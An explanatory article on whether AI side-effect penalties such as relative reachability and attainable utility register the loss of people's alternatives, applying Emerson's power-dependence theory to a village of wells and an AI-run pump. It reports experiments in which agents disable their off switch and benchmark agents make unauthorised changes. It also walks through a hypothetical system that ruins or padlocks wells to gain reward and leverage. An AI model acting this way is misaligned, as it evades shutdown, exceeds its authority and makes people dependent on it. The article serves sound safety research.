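# Do side-effect penalties on AI systems register the loss of human alternatives?

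## What is a side-effect penalty, and what is a human alternative?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward when the system changes its environment more than its task requires. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to prevent damage that nobody had thought to forbid. The best-known, relative reachability, penalizes the system for states of the world that it can no longer bring about. A system can also harm people with less physical damage, by removing the other ways they had of getting something they need, so that they have to get it from the system. Asking whether a side-effect penalty responds to that kind of loss combines an idea from machine learning with one from sociology.

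### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. A reward that covers only one part of a large environment gives the robot no reason to protect the rest, so even a tiny advantage for the task can lead it to damage something else.

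Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run commands on a user's computer, now cause side effects when they handle files. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user wants a script that appends one file to another and will also run cleanly a second time. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. On average, frontier agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm that the task was built to reveal. Weaker agents had already caused harm on these tasks, so the results don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use.

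*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower figure for email, calendar and support-ticket work. Of 2,211 runs across 11 models, 15.2% included a change that the user had not authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes were guesses at what an ambiguous request meant. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Both benchmarks depend on somebody listing, for each task, what the agent must leave alone, whereas a general side-effect penalty is supposed to work without that list.

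### Reward, baseline and penalty

The proposed penalties come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns from a numerical score. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, as the system's model represents it, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. In each state the system takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The *reward* is the number the system receives at each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

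Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.90 now. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard account, in which the *value* of a state under the policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from that state onward.

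Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add one more ingredient, an action that does nothing and has the same effect as switching the system off for a step. They then write the reward at each step as:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The *baseline* is the comparison state, such as the one that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. The deviation measure d quantifies the difference between the actual state and the baseline, and the weight β sets how many points of task reward the system loses per unit of deviation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same form and say it covers most proposals in the literature. Proposals differ in their choice of baseline, d and β. Relative reachability, for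 example, defines d as the system's loss of ability to reach a state, averaged over all states.

Krakovna and colleagues use two cases to explain what the weight does. A robot crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a slightly longer route, whereas a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. To use invented numbers, suppose the detour loses the first robot 1 point, the omelette earns the second robot 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs brings a total penalty of 6. The first robot takes the detour because it loses fewer points that way, and the second breaks the eggs because the omelette earns more than the penalty takes away. A flat ban on irreversible acts would have ruled out the omelette however much it was worth.

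The same arithmetic means that a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty for any side effect. A penalty can therefore fail to protect something in two ways. It may be positive but too small, which a designer can try to fix by raising β. Or it may be zero, in which case it stays zero however large β is.

The usual reason for penalising change, even though many changes are improvements, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Lindner and colleagues say the whole approach rests on this assumption. Amodei and colleagues argue that a random change to a world that is already fairly good by human standards is much more likely to make it worse than better. The penalty therefore uses change as a stand-in for harm. Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities", where an externality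 is an effect that falls on somebody other than the party who causes it. They add that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues build on this remark by pointing out that a single effect may be good for one party and bad for another.

A proxy of this sort can penalise changes that hurt nobody, and it can give too small a penalty to a minor change in the environment that greatly affects the people in it. Amodei and colleagues found a version of the second problem when they considered penalising a system's influence instead of its effects. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, is how much information a system's actions can carry about the future state of its environment. If the system has a button that can cut the electricity to a million houses, the button adds at most one bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a desk lamp,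 because pressing or not pressing it is a single yes-or-no choice.

### Dependence and power

The button matters so much because the million households have no other electricity. If every basement had a generator, the same machine pressing the same button would be a nuisance. The two cases differ only in what the households can fall back on.

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power around that variable. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objected to treating power as something a person or group simply has. X may dominate Y and still take orders from Z, so "X has power" is empty until somebody says over whom. In his view, power belongs to the relation between two parties and comes from one's dependence on the other.

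A's dependence on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B mediates, meaning how badly A wants what B can grant or withhold, and falls as those goals become more available outside the relation. The difficulty and expense of going elsewhere also matter, so a job offer in a distant city reduces an employee's dependence less than one across the street. Emerson called both relationships "proportional" but specified only their directions, leaving the exact way they combine to experiment.

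He then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance on A's part that B could potentially overcome, and set the two quantities equal:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

"Potentially" is there because B may never make a demand. The power exists all the same.

Emerson's example is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends more on a lender the more they want the house, and less the more capital other lenders offer. If the other lenders close, the remaining one has the same money, staff and rights as before, but the builder will now accept terms they would have rejected a month earlier. Neither factor describes the lender's own resources or abilities, so its power can grow while everything it can do by itself stays the same. This is true whether its competitors failed on their own or it drove them out.

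Another of Emerson's examples runs in the opposite direction. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, and they take turns. A third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A now has another playmate and depends less on B, so Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games, even if neither child understands why. B is still as good a playmate as before, and A would lose the advantage if C moved away.

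Emerson was mostly interested in how unbalanced relations return to balance, and he listed denying the stronger side alternatives as one way. When workers organise, for example, they gain power because their employer can no longer play one off against another. The stronger side can also gain power by denying alternatives to the weaker. Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, thought that the attention to balance distracted from how imbalance arises, and reworked the theory to explain what a party must do to get and keep power. People who need a service can offer something in return, get it elsewhere, take it by force or learn to do without. Anyone who wants power over them has to block all four options. Blau calls blocking the second "barring access to alternative suppliers", and his examples range from the only firm in town to the only child on the block with a bicycle.

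Blau also came closer to giving a measure of dependence, which is the gap in value between what the supplier provides and the second-best option. A supplier can widen that gap, and so gain power, by improving its own service or by making the second-best option worse. Customers benefit from the improvement, at least until the supplier starts making demands, but they get nothing from the sabotage. A measure of dependence alone would not distinguish the two, which is a reason to monitor the alternatives themselves as well as how much people rely on a system.

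*Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews decades of laboratory tests of these ideas. In the standard design, participants sit at fixed positions in a network and bargain in pairs over how to divide a fixed sum, and a pair that fails to agree gets nothing. According to the theory that grew out of Emerson's, a partner's best alternative limits how much anyone can extract from them, because a partner offered a worse deal will go elsewhere. Toshio Yamagishi and Karen Cook found in 1993 that participants in strong positions did gain more, as predicted. The theory's exact formula has done less well, coming ninth when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008. The general idea has lasted better. *Exchange and Power* (Hasenour and Harrell) still describes power as a feature of relations that emerges from dependence, with access to other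 partners as part of the explanation.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies this idea to AI assistants that accumulate a history of their users' habits, commitments and preferences. If users cannot move that history to another provider, they lose it when they switch. The other providers are still in business, but they have become worse alternatives, so by Emerson's definition the users have become more dependent.

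### Three wells and a pump

A human alternative is a way for a person to reach a goal without the AI system's cooperation. For example, the people of a village might get their daily water from any of three wells or from a pump that an AI system runs. The wells take more walking and hauling than the pump, but anybody can use them without the system.

Besides running the pump or doing nothing, the system can interfere with the wells in two ways. It can ruin a well by filling the shaft with rubble that nobody, including the system, can clear. Or it can padlock the cover and keep the key. The villagers then can't get to the water, although it is still there and the system can reopen the well at any time.

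The system could do either without a hostile purpose. If its reward counts the buckets that people fill at the pump, every closed well sends more people to the pump and raises the reward. The system might also bury a well by accident while laying a pipe. Emerson's account gives the same answer in both cases because it depends only on what the villagers can still do.

While all three wells are open, the villagers can refuse any terms the system might attach to the pump. If the wells are closed, they need just as much water but can get it only from the system. Of Blau's other ways to avoid dependence, going without water is impossible, trade works only if the villagers have something that affects the system's reward, and force works only if they can break into the pump house. The system pumps no more water per hour than before, but the villagers are now likely to comply if it ever asks for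 something.

On an ordinary day, the pump runs and nobody goes thirsty. Someone comparing the village before and after would find three wells filled with rubble or padlocked, but otherwise the same houses, fields and full buckets. Does a penalty on changed states rise when the system closes a well, and does it rise more when that well is the last one?

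## Whose abilities does relative reachability measure?

The relative reachability penalty rises when the AI system loses some of its own ability to bring about states of the world. The formula has no term for what anyone else can do. If the system closes a village well, the penalty therefore rises only as much as the closure reduces the system's own abilities, regardless of how much the villagers lose.

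### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy of the AI system, and N is the number of steps the system takes to get from x to y under that policy. Chance may affect N, so E averages over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ shrinks the score for each step of delay. "Max over π" means that the score comes from the policy that does best at getting to y.

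The system's current state scores 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. With γ at 0.99, a state it is sure to reach in five steps scores about 0.95. If the attempt has an even chance of failing for good, the score halves to about 0.48. Setting γ to 1 gives *undiscounted* reachability, which is the system's maximum probability of ever reaching y.

Every policy in this formula is a policy for the AI system. The formalism has only one decision-maker, and people's behaviour, like the weather, is part of the rule by which one state follows another. That behaviour can still affect R. If a villager draws water at the east well every morning, then just by waiting, the system can "reach" the state where the villager's bucket is full of well water. But R is not calculated over the villager's possible plans. If the villager could use the west well but never does because the east one is closer,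 that fallback adds nothing to R unless the system can get the villager to go there.

### From one state to all of them

The simplest penalty that uses R is *unreachability*, which equals 1 − R(actual state; baseline). It measures how hard it would be for the system to reach the baseline from its current state. After any irreversible change, R is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum of 1. Breaking one vase is therefore penalized as much as breaking a hundred, so the penalty gives a system that has to break something for its task no reason to avoid breaking more. Rewarding a system for being able to return to its starting state has the same flaw. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the system would lose as much reward for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

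Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

For each state s in S, the set of all states, the formula takes the system's ability to reach s from the baseline and subtracts its ability to reach s from its actual state. A positive difference is a loss and stays in the sum. The "max" turns a negative difference, a gain, into 0. Dividing the sum by |S|, the number of states, gives the average loss.

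Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases that nobody can mend. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the system can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only that state and the one with both broken. Losing two of the four states gives an undiscounted penalty of 1/2. Breaking both vases loses three states and gives a penalty of 3/4, whereas the unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

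Relative reachability is a sum over states of the world, and each term in the sum is about what the system can do. If the system keeps access to a state that everybody else has lost, the term for that state is 0. People often describe relative reachability as a penalty on changes to the world, in contrast to measures of an agent's power. That description is half right, because the sum runs over states of the world and gives each one the same weight whether or not it is useful for the system's task.

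### The Box test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid-based environments for testing safety, each with a performance score hidden from the agent. In one of them, Box, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. Even this push is not fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back.

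Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent 50 points for reaching the goal and deducted 1 for each move. They scaled the hidden score so that 0 meant pushing the box into the corner and 1 meant taking the longer, safer route. An agent with no penalty scored 0. An agent with the unreachability penalty also scored 0 under all three baselines they tried, because it received the maximum penalty for either push and the corner route was quicker. An agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 under all three baselines, because pushing the box into the corner rules out every state where the box is anywhere else.

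For each penalty, they tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that performed best, which a designer can't do for side effects that nobody has foreseen. The result for relative reachability therefore shows that a suitable weight exists, but gives little indication of how easily a designer would find it. The evidence that unreachability fails is stronger, since even the best of the eight values gave 0.

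The agent is also alone in Box, so when it can no longer reach a state, nobody can. The test therefore can't show whether the penalty responds to the agent losing access or to everyone losing access.

### The difference from empowerment

Empowerment treats a button that controls the power to a million houses like a desk-lamp switch. It grows roughly with the number of states that the agent can reliably reach. Relative reachability also depends on what the agent can reach, so a designer might expect penalising any drop in empowerment to give the same result.

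Krakovna and colleagues show why that would miss some side effects. Empowerment can stay the same when the agent loses one reachable state and gains another. In the room with two vases, a system that has broken only the first vase can reach two states, and so can a system that has broken only the second, so each has one bit of empowerment. Relative reachability distinguishes the two situations. If the first vase is broken, and only the second would have been broken in the baseline, the penalty is 1/4, because the system has lost access to one of the four states and the formula doesn't offset that loss with the state it gained.

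The description of relative reachability as a penalty about the world fits best here. If a system filled in one well and dug another, its empowerment might stay the same, but relative reachability would still register the loss of the old well. The penalty records which states the system can no longer reach, not its overall power, but these are still the system's losses.

### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their penalty, attainable utility, uses a set of extra reward functions that need have nothing to do with the system's task. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, for n such functions, it is:

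d(actual; baseline) = (1/n) × Σ over r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(actual)|

V_r(s) is the highest discounted total of reward r that the system could collect starting from s. Like R, it is a maximum over the system's own policies. The absolute value makes gains count as much as losses. If the set has one reward function for each state, which gives 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and the system can collect that reward only once, then V_r becomes reachability. The formula then differs from relative reachability only in how it treats gains.

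Turner and colleagues deliberately measured the system's abilities, because they were worried about designers who give a system the wrong reward function and want to correct it later. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment while following a faulty reward function. Fixing the function afterwards doesn't help, because the robot can no longer make the widgets its designers wanted. A robot that stays able to pursue many goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down. In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used 30 reward functions that assigned random numbers to states, and found that as few as five were enough.

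In one of those gridworlds, a person paces back and forth in the agent's path and disappears if the agent bumps into them. Attainable utility and relative reachability both kept the agent from bumping into the person. Neither formula refers to people, so they protected the person the same way they protected a crate in another test. Once the person is gone, the agent can't reach any state that includes the person. What the person could do before the collision doesn't affect the result.

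### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues started their 2020 paper from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. So they added a reward for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random, where each possible task is to reach one particular state:

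extra reward = β × D × Σ over i of F(i) × E[γ^max(N, N′)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is set to be equal for all tasks. β is the weight of future tasks relative to the present one. D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that. N is the number of steps the system would need to complete task i from its actual state, and N′ is the number that an imaginary reference agent would need from the baseline. The formula uses the larger of N and N′ because the reward arrives only when both the system and the reference agent have finished the task.

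Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is five steps from the system's actual state but only two from the baseline. The credit is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, but it would have been 0.81 if the system had stayed as close to the goal as the reference agent. The shortfall of 0.22 is exactly the loss that relative reachability would record for that state. If the distances are swapped, the credit is still 0.59 because the reference agent is slower. The system gets nothing extra for being closer, and relative reachability records no loss. This match holds for every goal in a deterministic environment, where chance plays no part. Since the system's actions also don't alter the baseline here, the extra reward gives it the same incentives as relative reachability.

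In the Box environment, an agent with the exact version of this reward caused no side effects. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start pushed the box into the corner every time. Exact calculation takes too much computation in larger environments, so the same researchers also trained a neural network to estimate the reward. With that estimate, the agent caused an average of 0.22 side effects per episode in Box. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the estimate reduced the average from 3 to about 1.

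The reference agent follows the same optimal policy for the future task as the system does, so the comparison is between the system and a copy of itself that did nothing, not between the system and a person. People's interests enter only through the tasks they might later give the system. The system's abilities are a reasonable substitute for what people get done through it, since people lose when it becomes less able to help them, but a poor substitute for what people can do without it, which is where their alternatives lie. The system's abilities represent people's own abilities better when people already depend on it more.

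### The off switch

An off switch lets people stop a system without its cooperation, so it is a human alternative in the same sense as the wells. It differs from the vases and the box in that the system gains many abilities by disabling it, while people lose one.

How a penalty scores this depends on whether it counts gains. The "max" in relative reachability gives a *truncated* difference, which counts only losses, while the vertical bars in attainable utility give an *absolute* difference, which counts both losses and gains. A designer can use either difference with either penalty.

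Turner and colleagues built a test in which the agent is shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. It can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to accept shutdown with the task unfinished. One of the baselines Krakovna and colleagues used in this test was the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that baseline the agent is off and can't act. If the agent stays on and can reach a given state in two steps, then with γ at 0.99 that state's reachability is 0.98 from the actual state and 0 from the baseline. The truncated difference is max(0 − 0.98, 0), or 0, and the absolute difference is 0.98.

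With this baseline, the agents disabled the switch under every truncated version of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under any absolute version. In Turner and colleagues' own experiments, relative reachability and a decrease-only form of attainable utility also failed the test, while the full form of attainable utility passed.

When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents left the switch alone under all their penalties, probably because disabling it is irreversible. But when Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility with that baseline, the agent failed the test. The post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes this as the one exception in otherwise similar results, and describes the overall agreement as encouraging.

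An absolute difference isn't always enough. A simpler version of attainable utility, which compared acting now with waiting for a single step, also failed. Turner and colleagues explain this with a reward function that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their γ of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. The difference approaches 250 only if the comparison continues until the shutdown has happened, so the version that passed the test simulated several more steps of doing nothing.

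The same arithmetic applies when removing a human option makes other states easier for the system to reach. Suppose that the villagers' use of the wells keeps the water table low, and that the pump can't fill a large tank until the wells are closed. The system could already reach a full tank by padlocking the wells, which would take water from the villagers, and then running the pump. Padlocking a well brings the full tank one step closer, and with γ at 0.99 one step changes the reachability of a state by at most 0.01. That gain adds nothing to a truncated penalty and very little to an absolute one.

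The off switch produced a large difference because the agent's chance to disable it was about to run out. An absolute penalty can therefore protect a human option that is about to be used against the system, but it gives little protection to one the system could remove at any time, because the system gains little by removing it. The calculation leaves out the villagers' own loss in both cases.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can also discourage the system from making changes that people want. If a well is about to collapse and the system shores it up, the system can then reach states that it would have lost by doing nothing. An undiscounted absolute penalty would be as large for this repair as for wrecking a sound well. A truncated penalty would be zero for the repair, but it would also be zero for disabling the off switch.

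### Later comments

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described relative reachability as comparing the options the agent has after acting with those it would have had if it had done nothing. Krakovna saw relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task reward as variations on one idea: "It's all about the agent preserving its future options." Krakovna also expected that the best possible measure would still involve a change in available options, but was much less sure what the baseline should be.

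*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) instead defines harm by what happens to the people affected. In its small simulated world, people ask an AI system for water, and the system does harm if it gives them poisoned water or misses the deadline. The people have no way of fetching water for themselves, so the measure can register that somebody went thirsty but not that somebody lost an independent source of water.

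Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure of side effects probably can't be neutral about human values. One remedy would be to give more weight to the states or tasks that matter most to people, which Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested for relative reachability. A designer could give a high weight to every state in which the wells are open. That would raise the penalty for ruining a well, but the measure would still track the system's ability to reach those states. If the system kept the key to a padlocked well, and γ were 1, the loss would be 0 whatever the weights.

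A note that Krakovna added to the interview describes a more direct threat to human autonomy. A system rewarded for preserving options may try to stop people from using them up, for example by taking food away from somebody who is about to eat it. Krakovna warned that if designers don't remove this incentive, the system may have a reason to take control of its environment to keep people from eliminating options. The options it would be protecting are its own, and people's own choices can reduce them.

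## When does removing an alternative raise the penalty, and by how much?

Under relative reachability, an AI system that permanently ruins a village's wells one by one receives the largest penalty for the first well and the smallest for the last. If it instead padlocks the wells and keeps the key, it receives little or no penalty. These results are original hand calculations from the published formula, not experimental findings, and some depend on simplifying assumptions.

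### Ruining three wells

The village has an east, a west and a north well, each either intact or permanently ruined. The system's model also contains other yes-or-no features, such as whether a lantern is lit or a gate is open, which the system can set either way at any time. Its actions always work, it changes one thing per step, and nothing else in the village changes. Reachability is undiscounted, so a state scores 1 if the system can ever reach it and 0 if it can't.

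The comparison uses the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed if the system had done nothing in the latest step, so each penalty covers a single act. If the system ruins the east well and then the west well, the baseline for the first act is a village with three intact wells, and the baseline for the second is a village that has already lost the east one.

Leaving out the lantern and the gate, three wells with two conditions each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. While all three wells are intact, the system can reach all eight, because it can ruin any wells it likes. Once the east well is gone, it can reach only the four configurations in which that well is ruined. The penalty is the number of configurations the system has lost, divided by eight:

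| Well the system ruins | Reachable in the baseline | Reachable afterwards | Lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (first) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| West (second) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| North (third) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

The lantern and the gate make no difference. They multiply every count by four, including the total, so the first well now loses the system 16 states out of 32, which is still 1/2. With w wells intact before the act and k features that the system can set freely, the penalty is:

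(2^w − 2^(w−1)) × 2^k / (2^3 × 2^k) = 2^(w−4)

Relative reachability was meant to keep rising as damage increases, and so to avoid what Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called the "what the hell effect" of penalties that count only the first irreversible act. In the village, the penalty does rise with each ruined well, from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8. But it can never exceed 1, and each ruined well halves what the system has left to lose, so each adds less than the one before and a milder form of the effect remains.

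### Falling penalties and rising dependence

The villagers' dependence on the pump, in Emerson's sense, changes in the opposite direction. When the east well is lost, the people who used it have to walk further, but when the north well is lost, nobody has an alternative to the pump.

The economist Friedrich Hayek discussed almost the same case. *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (Hayek, 1981) argues that a seller normally coerces nobody by naming a high price, because the offer adds to the buyer's choices. It makes an exception for somebody who controls the whole water supply of an oasis and uses it to extract unusual services from people who would die without it. In an earlier version of the example, quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, people settle near a spring expecting water at a reasonable price, then find that they have no choice, "perhaps because a second spring dried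 up". The loss of the second spring changes the position of the first spring's owner, even though the first spring is unchanged.

On Hayek's view, nearly all the harm comes from removing the last well, while on Emerson's theory it builds up as each well is removed. Neither gives any reason to penalize removing the first well four times as heavily as removing the last (1/2 versus 1/8).

The formula also gives a well the same weight as any other breakable object. Suppose the village square has a sundial that nobody could mend if it broke. Breaking it while everything else is intact adds a penalty of 1/2, the same as ruining a well. Breaking it after one well is ruined adds 1/4, the same as ruining a second well. In general, the nth permanent loss of a yes-or-no feature adds 1/2^n, whatever the feature is. If the system has already broken the sundial and ruined two wells, ruining the villagers'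 last well adds only 1/16. If it has already broken ten ornaments and ruined two wells, ruining the last well adds 1/8,192.

When the penalty shrinks with each ruined well, a system can gain by ruining several wells even if it would lose by ruining only one. Suppose that every ruined well brings the system 10 extra points of task reward, because more people come to the pump, and that the weight β is 30. The penalties for the three wells are then 15, 7.5 and 3.75 points. Ruining one well leaves the system 5 points worse off and ruining two leaves it 2.5 points worse off, but ruining all three leaves it 3.75 points better off. If later rewards count about as much as early ones, a system that plans ahead will therefore ruin all three.

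The assumption of equal gains may understate the reward for closing the last well, because the villagers can avoid the pump as long as one well is open. If closing the last well earns 10 points, a designer has to set β above 80 to protect it. At that weight, the penalty for breaking the sundial in an otherwise undamaged village is 40 points, and the system will give up a good deal of useful work to avoid minor damage to things nobody needs.

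### The padlock

Now suppose the system padlocks the covers instead of filling in the shafts. It has the only key and can lock or unlock one well in a single step. From any configuration of open and locked wells, it can still reach all eight, so the undiscounted penalty is 0 for every well.

A discount factor below 1 makes the penalty positive, because unlocking takes time. Take any configuration in which the east well is open, and suppose the system needs n steps to reach it from the baseline. After padlocking the east well it needs n + 1. The loss for that configuration is:

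γ^n − γ^(n+1) = γ^n × (1 − γ)

If the system had ruined the well, the reachability of the same configuration would have dropped from γ^n to 0. The penalty for padlocking the well is therefore 1 − γ times the penalty for ruining it, or 1% when γ is 0.99. With three wells and no other features, the penalty is about 0.495 for ruining the first well and about 0.005 for padlocking it, although the villagers can't draw water from it in either case.

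Padlocking each of the other two wells also adds about 0.005 to the penalty, because no configuration is permanently lost. All three padlocks together add about 0.015, whereas ruining all three wells adds about 0.87. Counting gains as well as losses would double the padlock figure, because the locked configurations are now a step closer, but it would still be tiny.

The discount measures delay for the system. If the system needed ten steps to remove a padlock, the penalty would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of the penalty for ruin. If it needed 69 steps, the penalty would be about half. The calculation doesn't include how long the villagers go without the well, so a padlock that stays on for twenty years incurs the same penalty as one that the system removes the next morning.

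A designer also can't fix this by making small penalties count for more. Switching off the lantern puts every state with a lit lantern one step further away, so it incurs the same penalty as locking a well. To outweigh a gain of 10 points from a padlock, β would have to be about 2,000, and the penalty for switching off the lantern would then be about 10 points too. Lowering γ has the same drawback, because it raises the penalty for every delay, harmless or not.

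The difference between the two penalties also affects which method the system chooses. If ruining a well and padlocking it send the same number of people to the pump, a system with β at 30 is penalized about 15 points for ruining the first well and 0.15 for padlocking it, so it will choose the padlock. That is better for the villagers in one respect, since somebody may later get the key. But the key lets the system offer to open a well or threaten to keep it shut, whereas filling in the wells would have left it in control of only the pump. By Emerson's definition, the villagers now depend on the system for both sources of water.

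Krakovna acknowledged in 2018 that people might care about some effects that leave future options no worse than the default outcome does. The padlock is such an effect if only the system's options count.

### Putting more weight on the wells

A designer who weights states by how much they matter to the villagers could ignore the lantern and the sundial, give no weight to the configuration with all three wells ruined, and split the weight equally among the seven configurations with at least one intact well.

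Ruining the east well removes four of those seven from the system's reach. The three that remain have only the west well intact, only the north well intact, or both intact. Ruining the west well removes two more, and ruining the north well removes the last, so the penalties are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each is slightly higher than before, but the penalty for ruining the first well is still four times the penalty for ruining the last.

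With any nonnegative weights, the undiscounted penalty for ruining a particular well is at least as high when the villagers have two others as when they have none. If the north well is ruined last, the system loses only the configuration in which that well alone is intact. If it is ruined first, the system loses that configuration and three others.

Without favouring a particular well, a designer can at best make the penalties equal. Putting a third of the weight on each configuration with exactly one intact well gives penalties of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Putting all the weight on the configuration with only the north well intact gives 0, 0 and 1 if the north well is lost last, but 1, 0 and 0 if it is lost first, so the designer would have to know the order in advance to put the penalty on the last loss.

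### Goals that several states can satisfy

The villagers don't want seven different configurations of wells. They want one thing, a well to draw from, and any of the seven provides it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a goal in this way, as a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. They then measure how likely a person is to reach any state in the set, with a discount for delay. The same definition works in relative reachability if the system's abilities take the place of the person's. For a goal G:

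R(x; G) = max over π of the probability that the system reaches some state in G from x

Let G be "some well is intact". The system scores 1 with three, two or one wells intact, because G already holds, and 0 with none. The penalties for losing the first, second and third wells are therefore 0, 0 and 1.

State weights can't produce this result because the penalty sums them, so each lost state adds its weight even if another state would have served just as well. When everything is deterministic, the reachability of a goal is the highest reachability of any state in the goal's set. Losing one of these states adds no penalty as long as the system can reach another equally well, but losing the last one adds the full penalty for that goal.

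When designing their future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues considered whether tasks with a single goal state were too simple. They expected such tasks to cover many complicated ones. For example, they said an agent that avoids breaking two vases can later do a task that involves both. This works for a task that needs both vases, but for a task that needs only one of them, no matter which, it works only while both are intact. The loss measured with single-state tasks is large when the first vase breaks, even though the agent can still do the task, and smaller when the second breaks and the agent can't.

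A penalty of 0 for each of the first two wells isn't right either. People who used the east well every morning have to change their routine, which is a policy side effect, though only the last well makes drawing well water impossible, which is a goal side effect. A village with one well also has nothing to fall back on if that well runs dry. A designer can include these concerns as further goals. Suppose the goals are "at least three wells are intact", "at least two are intact" and "at least one is intact", with weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each ruined well makes exactly one of these goals unreachable, so the penalties rise as the wells disappear:

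| What the penalty counts | First well | Second well | Third well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states equally | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Seven configurations with an intact well | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Three configurations with exactly one intact well | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The goal "some well is intact" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goals of at least three, two and one intact wells | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as drawing well water every morning for a year. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that even these goals become sets of states if each state includes a record of what has happened so far. Their examples are never entering a room and eating an apple after finishing the coffee.

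The same researchers prove that influence over many features can be worthless for every goal a person might have. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives a great deal of such influence instead of one that lets the person attain any of their goals. Counting states has a related problem. Suppose the east well has three lamps, which the system can switch freely until it fills in the shaft and buries them. The well then has eight intact conditions and one ruined condition. Ruining it first incurs a penalty of 8/9, while ruining the plain west well first incurs 1/2, although both wells give the same water and the lamps make no difference to the goal "some well is intact".

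Replacing states with goals therefore corrects the size of the penalty, but somebody has to decide that the wells matter and that one can substitute for another. Using goals also doesn't solve the padlock problem. Even if the goal is "some well is open", a system with the key can achieve it when every well in the village is locked, so with γ at 1 the penalty is still 0.

### Which results depend on the assumptions?

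The exact fractions depend on how many conditions each well can have. If every well can be open, locked or ruined in the same model, ruining one cuts the number of reachable configurations to a third, and the penalties become 2/3, 2/9 and 2/27, which fall faster than before. The padlock's penalty also drops from about 1% to about 0.5% of the penalty for ruin, because ruining a well now makes its locked configurations unreachable as well as its open ones.

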